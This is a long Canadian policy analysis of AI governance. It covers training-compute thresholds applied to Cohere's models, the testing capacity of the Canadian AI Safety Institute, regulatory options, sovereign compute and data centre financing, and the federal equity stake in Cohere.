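Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Command A, a model that Cohere released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters. If Cohere trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the estimate is:

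6 × (111 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.99 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Cohere's model is a tenth of one percent below the EU's training compute threshold. Another 20 billion tokens of training data would put it above, and so could the later training that turns a raw model into a useful product, which the EU also counts. To reach California's threshold, Cohere would have had to train the same model on about 150 trillion tokens.

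A newer model is not necessarily closer to the threshold, because many developers now build sparse models. These use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. The other models in the table are invented.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model with 200 billion parameters in total | 25 billion | 20 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
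| Command A | 111 billion | 15 trillion (assumed) | 9.99 × 10²⁴ | Almost exactly at the line | No |
| Larger successor | 300 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Very large model | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Canada's choice of threshold could therefore decide whether Cohere, its main model developer, has any duties. Under the EU's threshold, Cohere might have duties for one model but not the next. Under California's, the law would cover almost only foreign companies until Cohere trained a model with about ten times the compute estimated for Command A, and a revenue threshold could exempt it for longer.

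Exempting Cohere would be convenient for a government that has offered to invest up to $1.6 billion in it, but there is also a safety argument for the higher threshold. The most capable models pose the severe risks, and they have usually needed the most compute. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, though, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it, and a small model can be trained on a large one's answers. A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory with billions in investment but few sales, even if it trained a dangerous model.

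Canada should probably require safety frameworks and incident reports from any developer, regardless of revenue, that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and have the power to designate a smaller model when tests show that it is dangerous. The EU's rules already apply to any model above 10²⁵ FLOP that Cohere sells there, which would limit the added cost to Cohere of a lower Canadian threshold. But a lower threshold would give a new Canadian regulator more models to oversee before it had shown that it could handle the largest ones.

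### What CAISI can do now

A power to designate dangerous models is only useful if someone in Canada can test them. CAISI would do that testing. Its funding commitments total $102 million: the original $50 million over five years, $50 million from AI for All, and $2 million for cyber defence research that Solomon announced on 3 December 2026. Global News reports that the $2 million covers research on AI-enabled attacks, the security of AI agents, and tools to detect threats earlier.

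If the second $50 million is also spread over five years, CAISI will have about $20 million a year while the two commitments overlap. That would pay for 100 people at $200,000 each if it all went to staff, but much of the money goes elsewhere. According to ISED, CAISI is a dedicated office inside the department and handles policy coordination and international engagement. Most of its research goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academics, and the National Research Council, which runs projects for the government.

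By early 2026, CIFAR had funded ten small projects and two larger ones, on AI-generated evidence in the justice system and bias against dialects. The National Research Council had started 13 projects, on topics such as deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous agents and ways to evaluate models. The research is useful, but a grant program works over years, and a government that gets a new model three weeks before release needs people who can start testing it that day.

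CAISI has gained some testing experience through its foreign partners. It contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint evaluations led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, and helped publish joint test results in February 2025. It has also signed agreements with counterparts abroad, including one with South Korea's institute in July 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) says the two institutes will exchange evaluation methods and work towards common standards.

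The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) has published much less on individual models. In July 2026 its website listed one blog post, about what evaluators should disclose when they report results, and no evaluation of a named frontier model. Some of its work may be secret for good reasons, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But AI for All promised "transparent evaluations", and hospitals and small businesses can't act on unpublished results.

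No law gives CAISI the right to examine a model, so it depends on what companies offer. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Solomon said he would ask CAISI to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office, according to Global News. In April he announced that CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Protocols describe what a company intends to do, but an evaluator needs the model, and probably logs as well, to find out whether they work. Nearly eight months later, the report does not appear to be public.

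Canada has used one restricted frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos, through Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organisations use the model to find security flaws in their own systems. Solomon confirmed in June that the government had joined, and Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that the access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. This is valuable protection for federal software, but it does not show whether the model is safe or give CAISI a say before its release.

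### Writing Canadian duties into law

Parliament could require every developer above the threshold to publish a framework, report incidents and let CAISI test a model before the developer offers it in Canada. This option would give Canada the most formal control. The AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, and Canada could copy that rule so that its regulator could serve orders on someone in the country.

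Companies' willingness to comply would depend partly on how much they earn in Canada. Suppose a developer earns $800 million a year from Canadian customers and the new duties cost it $5 million. It would have no commercial reason to leave. But if CAISI needed 30 days for its tests, the developer might release the model elsewhere first, and Canadian network defenders would spend a month without a model that attackers abroad could already use. The law would need to give those defenders a faster way to get access.

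Political pressure may matter more than compliance costs. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Trump also strongly opposes AI regulation. OpenAI's challenge to British Columbia's order for documents suggests that even a regulator with clear powers can wait months for information.

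This option would be failing if Cohere and other Canadian companies filed everything on time while foreign developers contested each order in court. Canada would then have put its own industry at a disadvantage without reducing the main risk. Repeated delays in releasing models to Canadian customers would also suggest failure, particularly if CAISI's tests seldom led a developer to change anything.

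### Recognising other jurisdictions' rules

Canada could instead accept compliance with a foreign law as compliance with its own. A developer that had filed a safety framework in California or an incident report in the EU would send the same document to the Canadian government, and failing to do so would break Canadian law. This would add almost no cost. If the arrangement were mutual, Cohere would also benefit, because it could prove its compliance once for several markets.

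In October the government took a small step in this direction by agreeing with the United Kingdom to work on compatible security standards that would make recognition possible, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries have not yet agreed to accept each other's test results.

Recognising foreign laws would also mean accepting their gaps, such as California's narrow definition of an incident. Someone would have to choose which laws to recognise while the major jurisdictions are, as BLG puts it, "actively diverging". If Congress overrode the state laws, Canada could lose the American filings it had planned to rely on. The clearest sign of failure would be another attack on a Canadian system that Ottawa learned about from researchers or the press, even though the developer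 had followed every foreign rule. A second sign would be Canada continuing to accept a recognised law as it grew weaker.

### Relying on voluntary agreements

Canada currently relies on voluntary commitments: the promises OpenAI made after Tumbler Ridge, the 2023 code of conduct, the Paris declaration, and a memorandum between CAISI and Cohere on safety research and testing. Such agreements are quick to make and can cover sensitive material that a company would fight to keep out of a formal legal process.

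The American experience shows that agreements with developers can produce real testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American frontier developers now give the government's centre early access to their models, although the centre has no permanent legal standing. Politics can also easily disrupt such a centre. A new director of the American one was pushed out after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

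Canada has less leverage over developers than the United States. The American government is a huge customer and can restrict a company's exports, so its requests are hard to refuse even when compliance is formally voluntary. Ottawa's best equivalent is its own purchasing. It could require any developer that sells frontier models to federal departments to give CAISI early access, which would need only a contract clause, not a new statute. The clause would not apply to companies that don't want federal business, and CAISI would have to offer something useful in return for access, such as expertise in French or in the security of Canadian infrastructure.

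When a voluntary agreement fails, the public may not find out, because nobody has to announce that a company declined a request. The government should publish each year how many foreign frontier models CAISI asked to test, how many it received before release, and whether it got versions without safeguards. If the number received stayed at zero, or if reports like the one on OpenAI remained unpublished, the agreements would reassure the public without protecting it.

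### Combining the three

The best option depends on the duty. For safety frameworks and audits, recognition gives Canada most of the benefit with little extra work, since the largest developers already prepare the documents for other governments. Incident reporting needs a Canadian law, because no foreign legislature has a reason to make companies tell the Canadian government about a failed attack on a Canadian archive. A fine for hiding such an attack would also be easier to defend in a trade dispute than a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model.

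Canada should start with testing agreements, backed by conditions on government purchases. A legal right to access would be of little use until CAISI had enough evaluators, and hiring them would strengthen domestic capacity even if a foreign developer refused to cooperate. Parliament could set a two-year deadline in the same law that created the duty to report incidents. If CAISI had the staff by then but had not tested a major foreign model before its release, the government would have to explain why it should not make access compulsory.

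## Deciding which parts of the AI supply chain to build in Canada

CAISI could test a foreign model thoroughly and still have to run it on foreign chips in a foreign company's cloud. The strategy's build-partner-buy rule is meant to help Canada decide which of these to build itself. Carney stated the rule more strictly at the launch than ISED did in writing. ISED allows buying "when appropriate", while Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto's Munk School, writing in the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options, quotes Carney as saying that "only after exhausting these options, will we buy from abroad". Under Carney's version, a department would have to rule out Canadian and allied suppliers before it could buy an American chatbot.

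Neither version specifies which danger a Canadian supplier should guard against. A foreign court could order a company to hand over Canadian data, a supplier or its government could cut off a service, or larger foreign customers could buy up computing capacity before Canadian companies get any. Protecting against one may not protect against the others.

### Data in Canada and data under Canadian law

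American law applies to data on a server in Canada if the company running the server is American, even though companies often call such data sovereign. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not reach data held abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. Investigators still need a warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the type of data. But a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer, so a Halifax hospital might never learn that its cloud company had disclosed patient records.

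Ownership is a better guide to this risk than location, but not a perfect one. A Canadian company with enough business in the United States can also come under American jurisdiction, and Canadian ownership of a data centre doesn't shield an American tenant. Bell Canada's *Bell AI Fabric to expand nation-building project in Saskatchewan* includes "tenant compute" in the cost estimate for Bell's planned data centre there, which suggests that tenants will own some of the machines. If one of those tenants were an American cloud company, an American court could order it to produce data stored in the centre.

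Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting their data and keeping the key, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled files. This works well for backups but less well for AI, since a model normally has to process data in readable form. The provider's promises help less. Microsoft pledged to protect Canada's "digital sovereignty" when it announced $7.5 billion in data centre spending, according to BetaKit's *Feds call for proposals to build large-scale data centres in Canada*. Microsoft would still have to obey an American order if it challenged the order in court and lost.

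The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to sign agreements that let each country's police send orders directly to the other's companies. Canada began negotiating one in 2022. An agreement could help Canadian police get records from a company like OpenAI, but it would also give American police faster access to data held by Canadian companies.

The Act deals only with disclosure. To stop a company from serving Canada, the US government would use other powers, such as sanctions or export controls, and encrypting a hospital's files would not keep its software running.

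### Six layers of dependence

The table gives an example of each choice and the danger it would guard against.

| Layer | Foreign dependence | Build | Partner | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Low | New plants and lines, against shortages | Power lines between provinces, against local shortages | Imported power, against brief gaps in supply |
| Chips | Almost total | A Canadian GPU factory, against export bans | Canadian designs made in an allied factory, against reliance on one designer | GPUs bought ahead of need, against short interruptions |
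| Data centres | High | Canadian-controlled sites, against foreign orders for data and being outbid | Time on allied supercomputers, against a lack of capacity | Space at an American company's Canadian site, against a lack of capacity |
| Cloud | Very high | A Canadian service for sensitive records, against foreign orders and withdrawal | A European provider, against pressure from Washington | An American service whose customers keep the encryption keys, against disclosure of stored files |
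| Models | High | A model trained in Canada, against withdrawal or changed terms | A model developed with Germany, against the cost of doing it alone | The best foreign model, against falling behind |
| Applications | Mixed | Software for Canadian health care or banking, against products that fit Canadian rules poorly | Open-source tools shared with allies, against lock-in | The best product with a right to export data, against lock-in |

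Electricity is the layer Canada controls best, but it could delay the others. ISED expects the country to need twice as much electricity infrastructure by 2050. Budget 2026 commits more than $50 billion to the sector, according to Blakes' *2026 Federal Budget* (2026), but most of the money will arrive too late for data centres planned for 2030. The budget's changes to clean-energy tax credits will cost an estimated $2.4 billion up to 2030–31 and $36.1 billion over the following eleven years. The budget includes no money for building power lines between provinces.

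Chips are the least realistic part of the supply chain for Canada to build. The country has no factory that makes GPUs, and even its chip design companies have tended to become American. AMD, an American chip company, bought Taalas; Tenstorrent, which Canadians founded, is now based in the United States but has reportedly lobbied Ottawa for sovereign AI contracts, according to BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon. An export ban would stop new deliveries but wouldn't switch off chips already in Canada, so a stock of GPUs would protect the country for a few years, until they wore out or fell too far behind newer chips.

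Cloud companies rent out computing by the hour, along with databases, security tools and other software that customers build their systems around. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold an estimated 85 percent of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66 percent worldwide, according to figures Khan takes from the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a think tank. A new Canadian data centre would not by itself reduce the three companies' share, because a customer whose system relies on Amazon's databases would have to rewrite part of it before moving.

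ISED warns that relying on foreign models gives their suppliers leverage, especially in government and defence. It also calls applications an emerging area in which Canada needs more companies and wider use. But a Canadian application that sends every question to an American model will fail if that model becomes unavailable, so the number of Canadian applications is a poor measure of the country's independence.

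### What Ottawa has promised

Most of the projects are still at an early stage. Their capacities shouldn't be added together, because the same megawatts may appear in more than one announcement.

| Commitment | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputer | Up to $890 million over seven years | Ottawa plans to name the lead organisation early in 2027 |
| Compute Access Fund | $1 billion | $118 million committed to 89 companies |
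| Large sovereign data centres | 850 MW proposed by 2030, with room to grow to 2.3 GW | Ottawa signs non-binding memoranda and had committed no funding by May |
| Budget 2026 pledge | 500 MW | Ottawa has not chosen the financial tools |
| Bell's Saskatchewan hub | 300 MW, plus a proposed 900 MW | The memorandum for the 900 MW is non-binding |

Only nonprofits, universities and similar organisations can lead the supercomputer project, though companies can join as partners. Mondaq's *Canada Launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) reports that the winner must offer significant services within 18 months of signing its agreement with Ottawa, so the deadline is in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The program requires Canadian ownership or legally enforceable control throughout the facility's life, but asks applicants only to explain how they will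 "prioritize" keeping data in Canada. Control should be the stricter requirement, given how the CLOUD Act works.

Until the machine is running, Canada can fill part of the gap through partnership. Its fastest supercomputer ranks 95th in the world, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. In the autumn, Canada joined the EU's shared supercomputing program, which lets Canadian researchers and businesses apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that ranks fifth. Solomon called this "compute power no one can build alone", according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canadians will compete for time with applicants from the other participating countries, so the arrangement suits research better than a public service that has to run every day.

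The Compute Access Fund is the only one of these programs already paying for computing on a large scale. It covers up to 50 percent of a small or medium-sized company's cloud costs, or up to 80 percent if the provider is Canadian-owned, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. Solomon said the first call drew 1,500 requests. At the average award so far of about $1.3 million, the full $1 billion would support roughly 750 companies, or fewer if many choose the higher subsidy.

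The gap between the two rates gives Canadian providers a large advantage. A company that owes an American provider $1 million pays $500,000 after the subsidy, the same as it would pay a Canadian provider that charged $2.5 million. Canadian providers could charge up to two and a half times the American price without losing a subsidised customer, and some of the money meant for startups could go towards higher prices. Ottawa should publish what subsidised companies pay per hour for comparable chips. If Canadian prices rose relative to foreign ones after the change, the fund would be enriching providers without adding much capacity.

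### How backstops and offtake agreements work

The 500 MW pledge is meant to solve a financing problem. Banks lend to data centre developers that have creditworthy customers on long-term contracts. Startups rarely qualify, so developers sell to large foreign companies instead. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) quotes Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, calling this a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem".

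In an offtake agreement, the government promises to buy the computing capacity and can resell it to Canadian companies. In a backstop, the companies sign the contracts and the government covers the developer's losses if they don't pay. Suppose a developer offers 10 MW to startups for $100 million a year (an invented price). Under an offtake agreement, Ottawa pays the $100 million and loses $30 million that year if startups take only 70 percent of the capacity at full price. If better chips halve the market price, Ottawa can resell everything and still lose $50 million. Under a backstop, Ottawa pays nothing if the startups pay their bills in full, and $30 million if they pay only 70 percent.

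A backstop therefore costs Ottawa less if the companies survive, while an offtake agreement lets it decide who gets the computing capacity. Solomon told BetaKit that the government had not decided exactly which instruments to use. In December 2024, the previous government committed $15 billion in debt and equity financing to a similar program for data centres, but The Logic reported that the program never launched.

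Bell's data centre project shows how expansion can depend on customers. According to BetaKit's *Bell announces $50 billion buildout to produce Canada’s largest data centre*, Bell and Saskatchewan agreed in March on a 300 MW site near Regina and in September on a path to 1.2 GW. Bell says it will expand in phases as it secures customers, and that it first needs permits and commercial agreements. Its partners would generate the additional power from natural gas, which avoids waiting for grid power but gives up the clean electricity that ISED counts among Canada's main advantages.

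### Comparing Canada's plans with American spending

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a single xAI site, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW. The 500 MW pledge equals 53 percent of that capacity, and the 850 MW proposed by 2030 equals 90 percent.

The funding gap is much wider. Canada has set aside about $2.8 billion in public funding for compute over several years: $2 billion from Budget 2024, $126 million of new money in Budget 2025 and $700 million from AI for All. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about US$725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At an assumed exchange rate of 1.38 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, that is about $1 trillion, or $2.7 billion a day, so Canada's total would cover about one day of the four companies' spending.

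These comparisons understate Canada's position in some ways and overstate it in others. The four companies serve customers worldwide, and their total includes data centres in Canada and Amazon's warehouses. Canada's figure leaves out private money, such as the $50 billion or more that Bell expects its hub to attract. Megawatts also measure electricity, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. However, xAI's site is already running, while Canada's 500 MW has only been promised. The two would also do different work. Training a frontier model requires a huge number of chips working together, but most Canadian companies adapt and run existing models, which they can do at several smaller sites.

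Canada's own needs are a better measure of the 500 MW target. Scott cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the country has 300 MW of AI data centre capacity. Another 500 MW would be a large increase, but it would meet only 9 percent of the 5.5 GW that commercial users may need by 2030. Mullin considers the target reasonable but expects it to be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. He helped design the federal compute strategy, so he is not a neutral judge of its successor.

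Construction costs explain why Ottawa is offering guarantees instead of building the capacity itself. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, estimates that each megawatt of a large data centre costs about $10 million to construct, plus more than $30 million for the computers. Mondaq's *Canada Promotes Investment In Sovereign, Large‑scale AI Data Centres* (2026) reports these figures but does not specify whether the dollars are Canadian or American. Even if they are Canadian, 500 MW would cost at least $20 billion, and all of Canada's public compute money would buy no more than 70 MW.

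### Building data centres and buying models

Khan argues that Carney's order of build, partner, then buy suits data centres but should be reversed for chips, models and most applications. Data centres are expensive and slow to replace, and Canada has the land, energy and skills to build them. Models improve faster than a government can complete a purchase, so a rule that favours Canadian ones could leave hospitals and businesses with worse tools. He would have Canada buy first, partner to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, and build only where a Canadian company has a lasting advantage or the data is especially sensitive.

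One weakness in this argument is that only part of a data centre lasts. By Brookfield's figures, computers make up at least three-quarters of the cost, and the owner has to replace them every few years, using more foreign chips. Building the site protects Canada well against foreign orders for data and against being outbid, but less well against a long ban on chip exports, because the owner could not replace the computers as they became obsolete.

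Buying models first could also leave Canada short of expertise. If every Canadian buyer chose the best foreign product, the country might lose the people it would need after a supplier withdrew. A government can buy a model in a month, but assembling a team that can train one takes longer. Khan accepts part of this point, since he wants Ottawa and large companies to keep backing Cohere, in which the government is taking a stake. His rule covers what public bodies and businesses should use, and it allows separate funding for Canadian research.

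With that addition, Khan's order is more convincing than Carney's. A hospital that must use a weaker Canadian model gives its patients worse care every day to guard against a cut-off that may never happen. It could instead use the best model and keep a tested alternative ready. Carney's order makes more sense for defence and a few other uses where even a brief interruption or a single disclosure would be very serious. Khan suggests sorting federal data by sensitivity to find those cases, and says departments often classify data too highly, which would make the list longer and more expensive than necessary.

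### Being able to change suppliers

Bruce Tong, a former banker who writes on AI and public finance, also writing in Policy Options, thinks that being able to leave a supplier matters more than owning one. He wants the government to check, before paying for any critical public system, whether Canada could run it under its own legal control, audit the data, and keep the service going if the supplier raised prices or left. If the best product fails this test, an agency could still buy it, but would have to put part of the contract's value into a "portability reserve" to pay for moving to another supplier. Because the rule would apply to suppliers from every country, it should be easier to defend in a trade dispute than a preference for Canadian companies.

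Tong does not propose a percentage, but a 5 percent reserve on a $20 million contract would provide $1 million. That could pay for copying the data into a common format, adapting a second model and rehearsing the switch once a year. The rehearsal is the most important part because an untested exit plan could fail when it is needed. A second model may handle the same questions differently, for example, and a hospital would have to check its answers before relying on it for patients.

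But the right to leave a provider is little use if every alternative is full, as Tong acknowledges. If the US government restricted the three largest cloud companies at once, most of the Canadian market would need a new provider in the same week. Telus, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, says in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada and TELUS advance work to build sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026) that its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, has sold out. Good contracts might be enough in a crisis that affected a single supplier, but to switch away from every American supplier, Canada would need some machines of its own.

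Keeping those machines idle would waste money. Ottawa could instead write an emergency clause into the agreements for its 500 MW. Startups would get the capacity at a discount and accept that hospitals, tax systems and cyber defence could take over part of it in an emergency. Electricity companies already offer cheaper power to factories that agree to shut down when supply is short. The clause would make the capacity less attractive to startups with customers to serve, so it should cover only as much as the critical services need.

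Ottawa could then report each year how many critical services had moved to a backup supplier in a rehearsal and how long the move took, which would be more useful than measuring megawatts. If Canada had 850 MW of sovereign capacity in 2030 but none of those services could use it within a few days, the program would have built a data centre industry but added little resilience.

### Protecting the communities that host data centres

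Building capacity also creates harms. A large data centre can strain the local grid and water supply, whether its owner is Canadian or foreign. More than two-thirds of Canadians oppose having one near their home, according to Angus Reid Institute polling in BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*. CP24's *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* (2026) reports that two Ontario municipalities, Oakville and Sault Ste. Marie, have paused data centre development and that the federal New Democrats want a national pause.

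Residents can end up paying for a data centre through their electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and equipment for a new site and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten years, the utility still has $400 million to recover, or $400 from each of a million households. A rule that data centres pay their full costs therefore has to cover early closure, for instance by requiring a deposit. Ontario has proposed a separate electricity rate for certain data centres and expects them to pay for the upgrades they need, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario launches data centre playbook*.

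Supplying the site with its own gas plant, as Bell plans to do for its expansion, spares other customers the cost of grid upgrades but adds emissions. Stephen Legault of the campaign group Environmental Defence says in *Statement from Stephen Legault* that 30 proposed data centres in Alberta could double the province's electricity demand and add at least 24 megatonnes of emissions a year. Demand and emissions would rise that much only if developers built all 30, which is unlikely because many proposals are competing for the same power and customers.

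The promised local benefits are also smaller than they first appear. Budget 2026 credits Bell's hub with more than 4,500 jobs, according to Gowling WLG. Bell Canada's breakdown lists up to 600 permanent jobs in operations and management. The rest are 800 to 1,200 temporary construction and technical jobs, and as many as 3,000 jobs elsewhere, an estimate based on experience in other markets.

In September 2026 the federal government responded with five principles for data centres. Projects should bring lasting local benefits, pay their own electricity costs, limit water use and environmental damage, be open about local effects, and offer strategic value to Canada. Twenty-three companies signed, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, Bell and Cohere, and the Federation of Canadian Municipalities supports the framework. The framework has no penalties and no binding definitions. Dru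 Jay, head of the advocacy group Council of Canadians, told CP24 that companies could break their commitments without consequences from Ottawa. According to BetaKit, Solomon responded that the provinces could write rules with "more legislative teeth".

Solomon is right that the provinces control most of the relevant decisions, including who gets connected to the grid. But Ottawa has more power than it uses in the framework. It is about to negotiate backstops and offtake agreements for 500 MW of capacity, and it can refuse to sign with a developer that won't accept enforceable limits on water use, a deposit against early closure and independent reports on emissions. These conditions would prevent Ottawa from using public guarantees to support projects that break its own principles, though they would not bind a company that built without federal help, such as Meta, which plans a 1 GW site in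 Alberta.

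## Funding Canadian AI developers and setting the terms

Ottawa has put most of its money for Canadian model developers into Cohere. It wants to make Cohere a national champion, a company that a government backs with money or contracts to keep an industry in the country. On 29 October 2026, Carney announced that the government would buy a stake in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion. BetaKit reports that this is probably the largest equity commitment any Canadian government has made to a technology company.

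### What Cohere sells and how its models compare

Cohere's main product is North, a workplace assistant for tasks such as summarising documents. The company also makes models for search, transcription, translation and coding. Customers can run them on their own machines, even ones with no internet connection, so a bank does not have to send its data to Cohere. Cohere (2026) reports 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, including RBC, TD Bank and Fujitsu. It also says its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, grew by 165 percent in the year to September, but gives no dollar figure.

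Independent tests place Cohere's models far behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. Command A+, an open-weight model released in May 2026, is the strongest Cohere model listed in Artificial Analysis' *Cohere*. It scores 6 in Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*, against a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic has replaced with a newer model, scores 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*, though that figure may come from an earlier and easier edition of the index.

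The scores are not proportional to usefulness, and they depend heavily on the choice of tests. At its launch, Command A+ scored 37 on an older edition, level with one of Anthropic's small models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). It also ranked first at not inventing answers to factual questions. The published figures imply that it answered about 9 out of 100 questions correctly and 13 wrongly, and declined the other 78. A bank that gives the model its own documents might prefer a model that declines to answer over one that guesses.

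Command A+ is less suited to programming or finding security flaws. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reports that the model scored 25 percent on a difficult coding test, up from 3 percent for its predecessor, but trailed the latest Chinese open models. Cohere is therefore not yet a frontier developer in the strict sense. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wants it to become one, and the company plans to spend part of the new money on training better models.

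### Earlier support and the German merger

The government announced in 2024 that it would give Cohere up to $240 million for computing capacity, and in 2025 it signed an agreement with the company to look for uses of AI in the public service, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Gowling WLG reports that departments are now deploying Cohere's products. The $240 million and the new investment of up to $1.6 billion total as much as $1.84 billion, not counting what departments pay for those products.

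In April 2026 Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, an AI developer in Heidelberg, Germany. Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, committed €500 million in financing, according to Cohere and Aleph Alpha's *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere*, by the German news agency dpa, describes the merger as effectively a takeover by Cohere. It also reports that Cohere now has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and that Heidelberg will remain a main research site.

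The merger gives Cohere German researchers and a route to European customers. It also gives the German government an interest in where the company hires and builds, so Ottawa, though a part owner, may have to compete with Berlin for the benefits.

### What the government has disclosed

*Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists Cohere's commitments. The table shows them alongside what the government has left out.

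| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $1.6 billion, in stages | Canada's percentage, the type of shares, the size and timing of each payment |
| Jobs | At least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030 | How officials will count them, and the penalty for missing the target |
| Compute | At least $1.7 billion for more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030 | How much of this Cohere would have spent anyway |
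| Location | Canadian incorporation and headquarters | How long the promise lasts, and whether a foreign buyer could take control |
| Safety | Cohere will "keep working" with CAISI | Any test that a model must pass |
| Oversight | Regular reporting on jobs and investment | Whether Canadians will see the reports, and whether Canada gets a board seat |

Solomon told BetaKit that the terms are commercially sensitive because the government is negotiating other investments, and publishing what it accepted from Cohere would weaken its position. This is a good reason to withhold details of the price, since the next company could demand the same deal, but a poor reason to withhold a safety condition or a limit on foreign control. Publishing those terms would help Ottawa by letting it tell every company that they are standard.

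The compute commitment would buy less capacity than its size suggests. At Brookfield's estimate of more than $40 million per megawatt, $1.7 billion would build about 42 MW at most. Nearly $1.3 billion of that would pay for computers, so it would go mainly to foreign chipmakers and their suppliers.

### How much of Cohere Canada is buying

News reports value Cohere at about $36 billion, so the federal commitment of $1.6 billion would equal 4.4 percent of the company if that valuation includes the new investment. Cohere states its valuation as 35.7 billion Canadian dollars, and the federal commitment is also in Canadian dollars.

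Cohere's wording also suggests that the valuation includes the new money. It says the funding round, which has a target of up to $7 billion, "would represent" a valuation of $35.7 billion, which makes sense if that figure depends on raising the full amount. On that reading, the company was worth $28.7 billion before the round. The two possible calculations are:

new money included: 1.6 ÷ 35.7 = 4.5%

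new money excluded: 1.6 ÷ (35.7 + 7) = 3.7%

Cohere could also raise less than the target. If it raised only $4 billion at the same price, including the full federal share, it would be worth $32.7 billion and Canada would own 4.9 percent. The best estimate is therefore a stake of 4 to 5 percent, if Ottawa pays the full $1.6 billion and gets no special discount.

Cohere's valuation has risen quickly. CNA's *AI startup Cohere valued at $6.8 billion in latest fundraising* gives the August 2025 figure, presumably in US dollars, which is about C$9.4 billion at the exchange rate used earlier. The company's value before the new round was roughly three times that. Recurring revenue grew to 2.65 times its level a year earlier, which could justify most of the increase.

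Private investors are investing too, which provides some check on the price. But several of them could also profit from Cohere's growth in other ways. Schwarz, which leads the round, wants to host Cohere's models in its own cloud, Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and Bell is building data centres. These companies might reasonably pay more for a share than an investor who could profit only from the share.

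### What the stake can influence

A 4.5 percent holding has little power by itself. Under federal and Ontario corporate law, shareholders need 5 percent of the voting shares to demand a meeting. Blocking a merger or the sale of nearly all of a company's assets takes more than a third of the votes cast. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) cites a count of more than 60 investors in Cohere, so Canada would need many allies to win a contested vote.

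Solomon says the investment gives Canada "a seat at the table", but he has not said whether that means a seat on the board. A board member could see the company's plans early and question them, though one vote would not decide much. A contractual veto over moving the headquarters or selling the company would be far stronger than a board seat, and a government can negotiate one regardless of how much of the company it owns.

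The type of shares also matters financially. If someone later bought Cohere for $10 billion, a 4.5 percent stake in ordinary shares would return $450 million, a loss of $1.15 billion. Startup investors often get preferred shares, which pay them back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. With preferred shares, Canada might recover most of its money.

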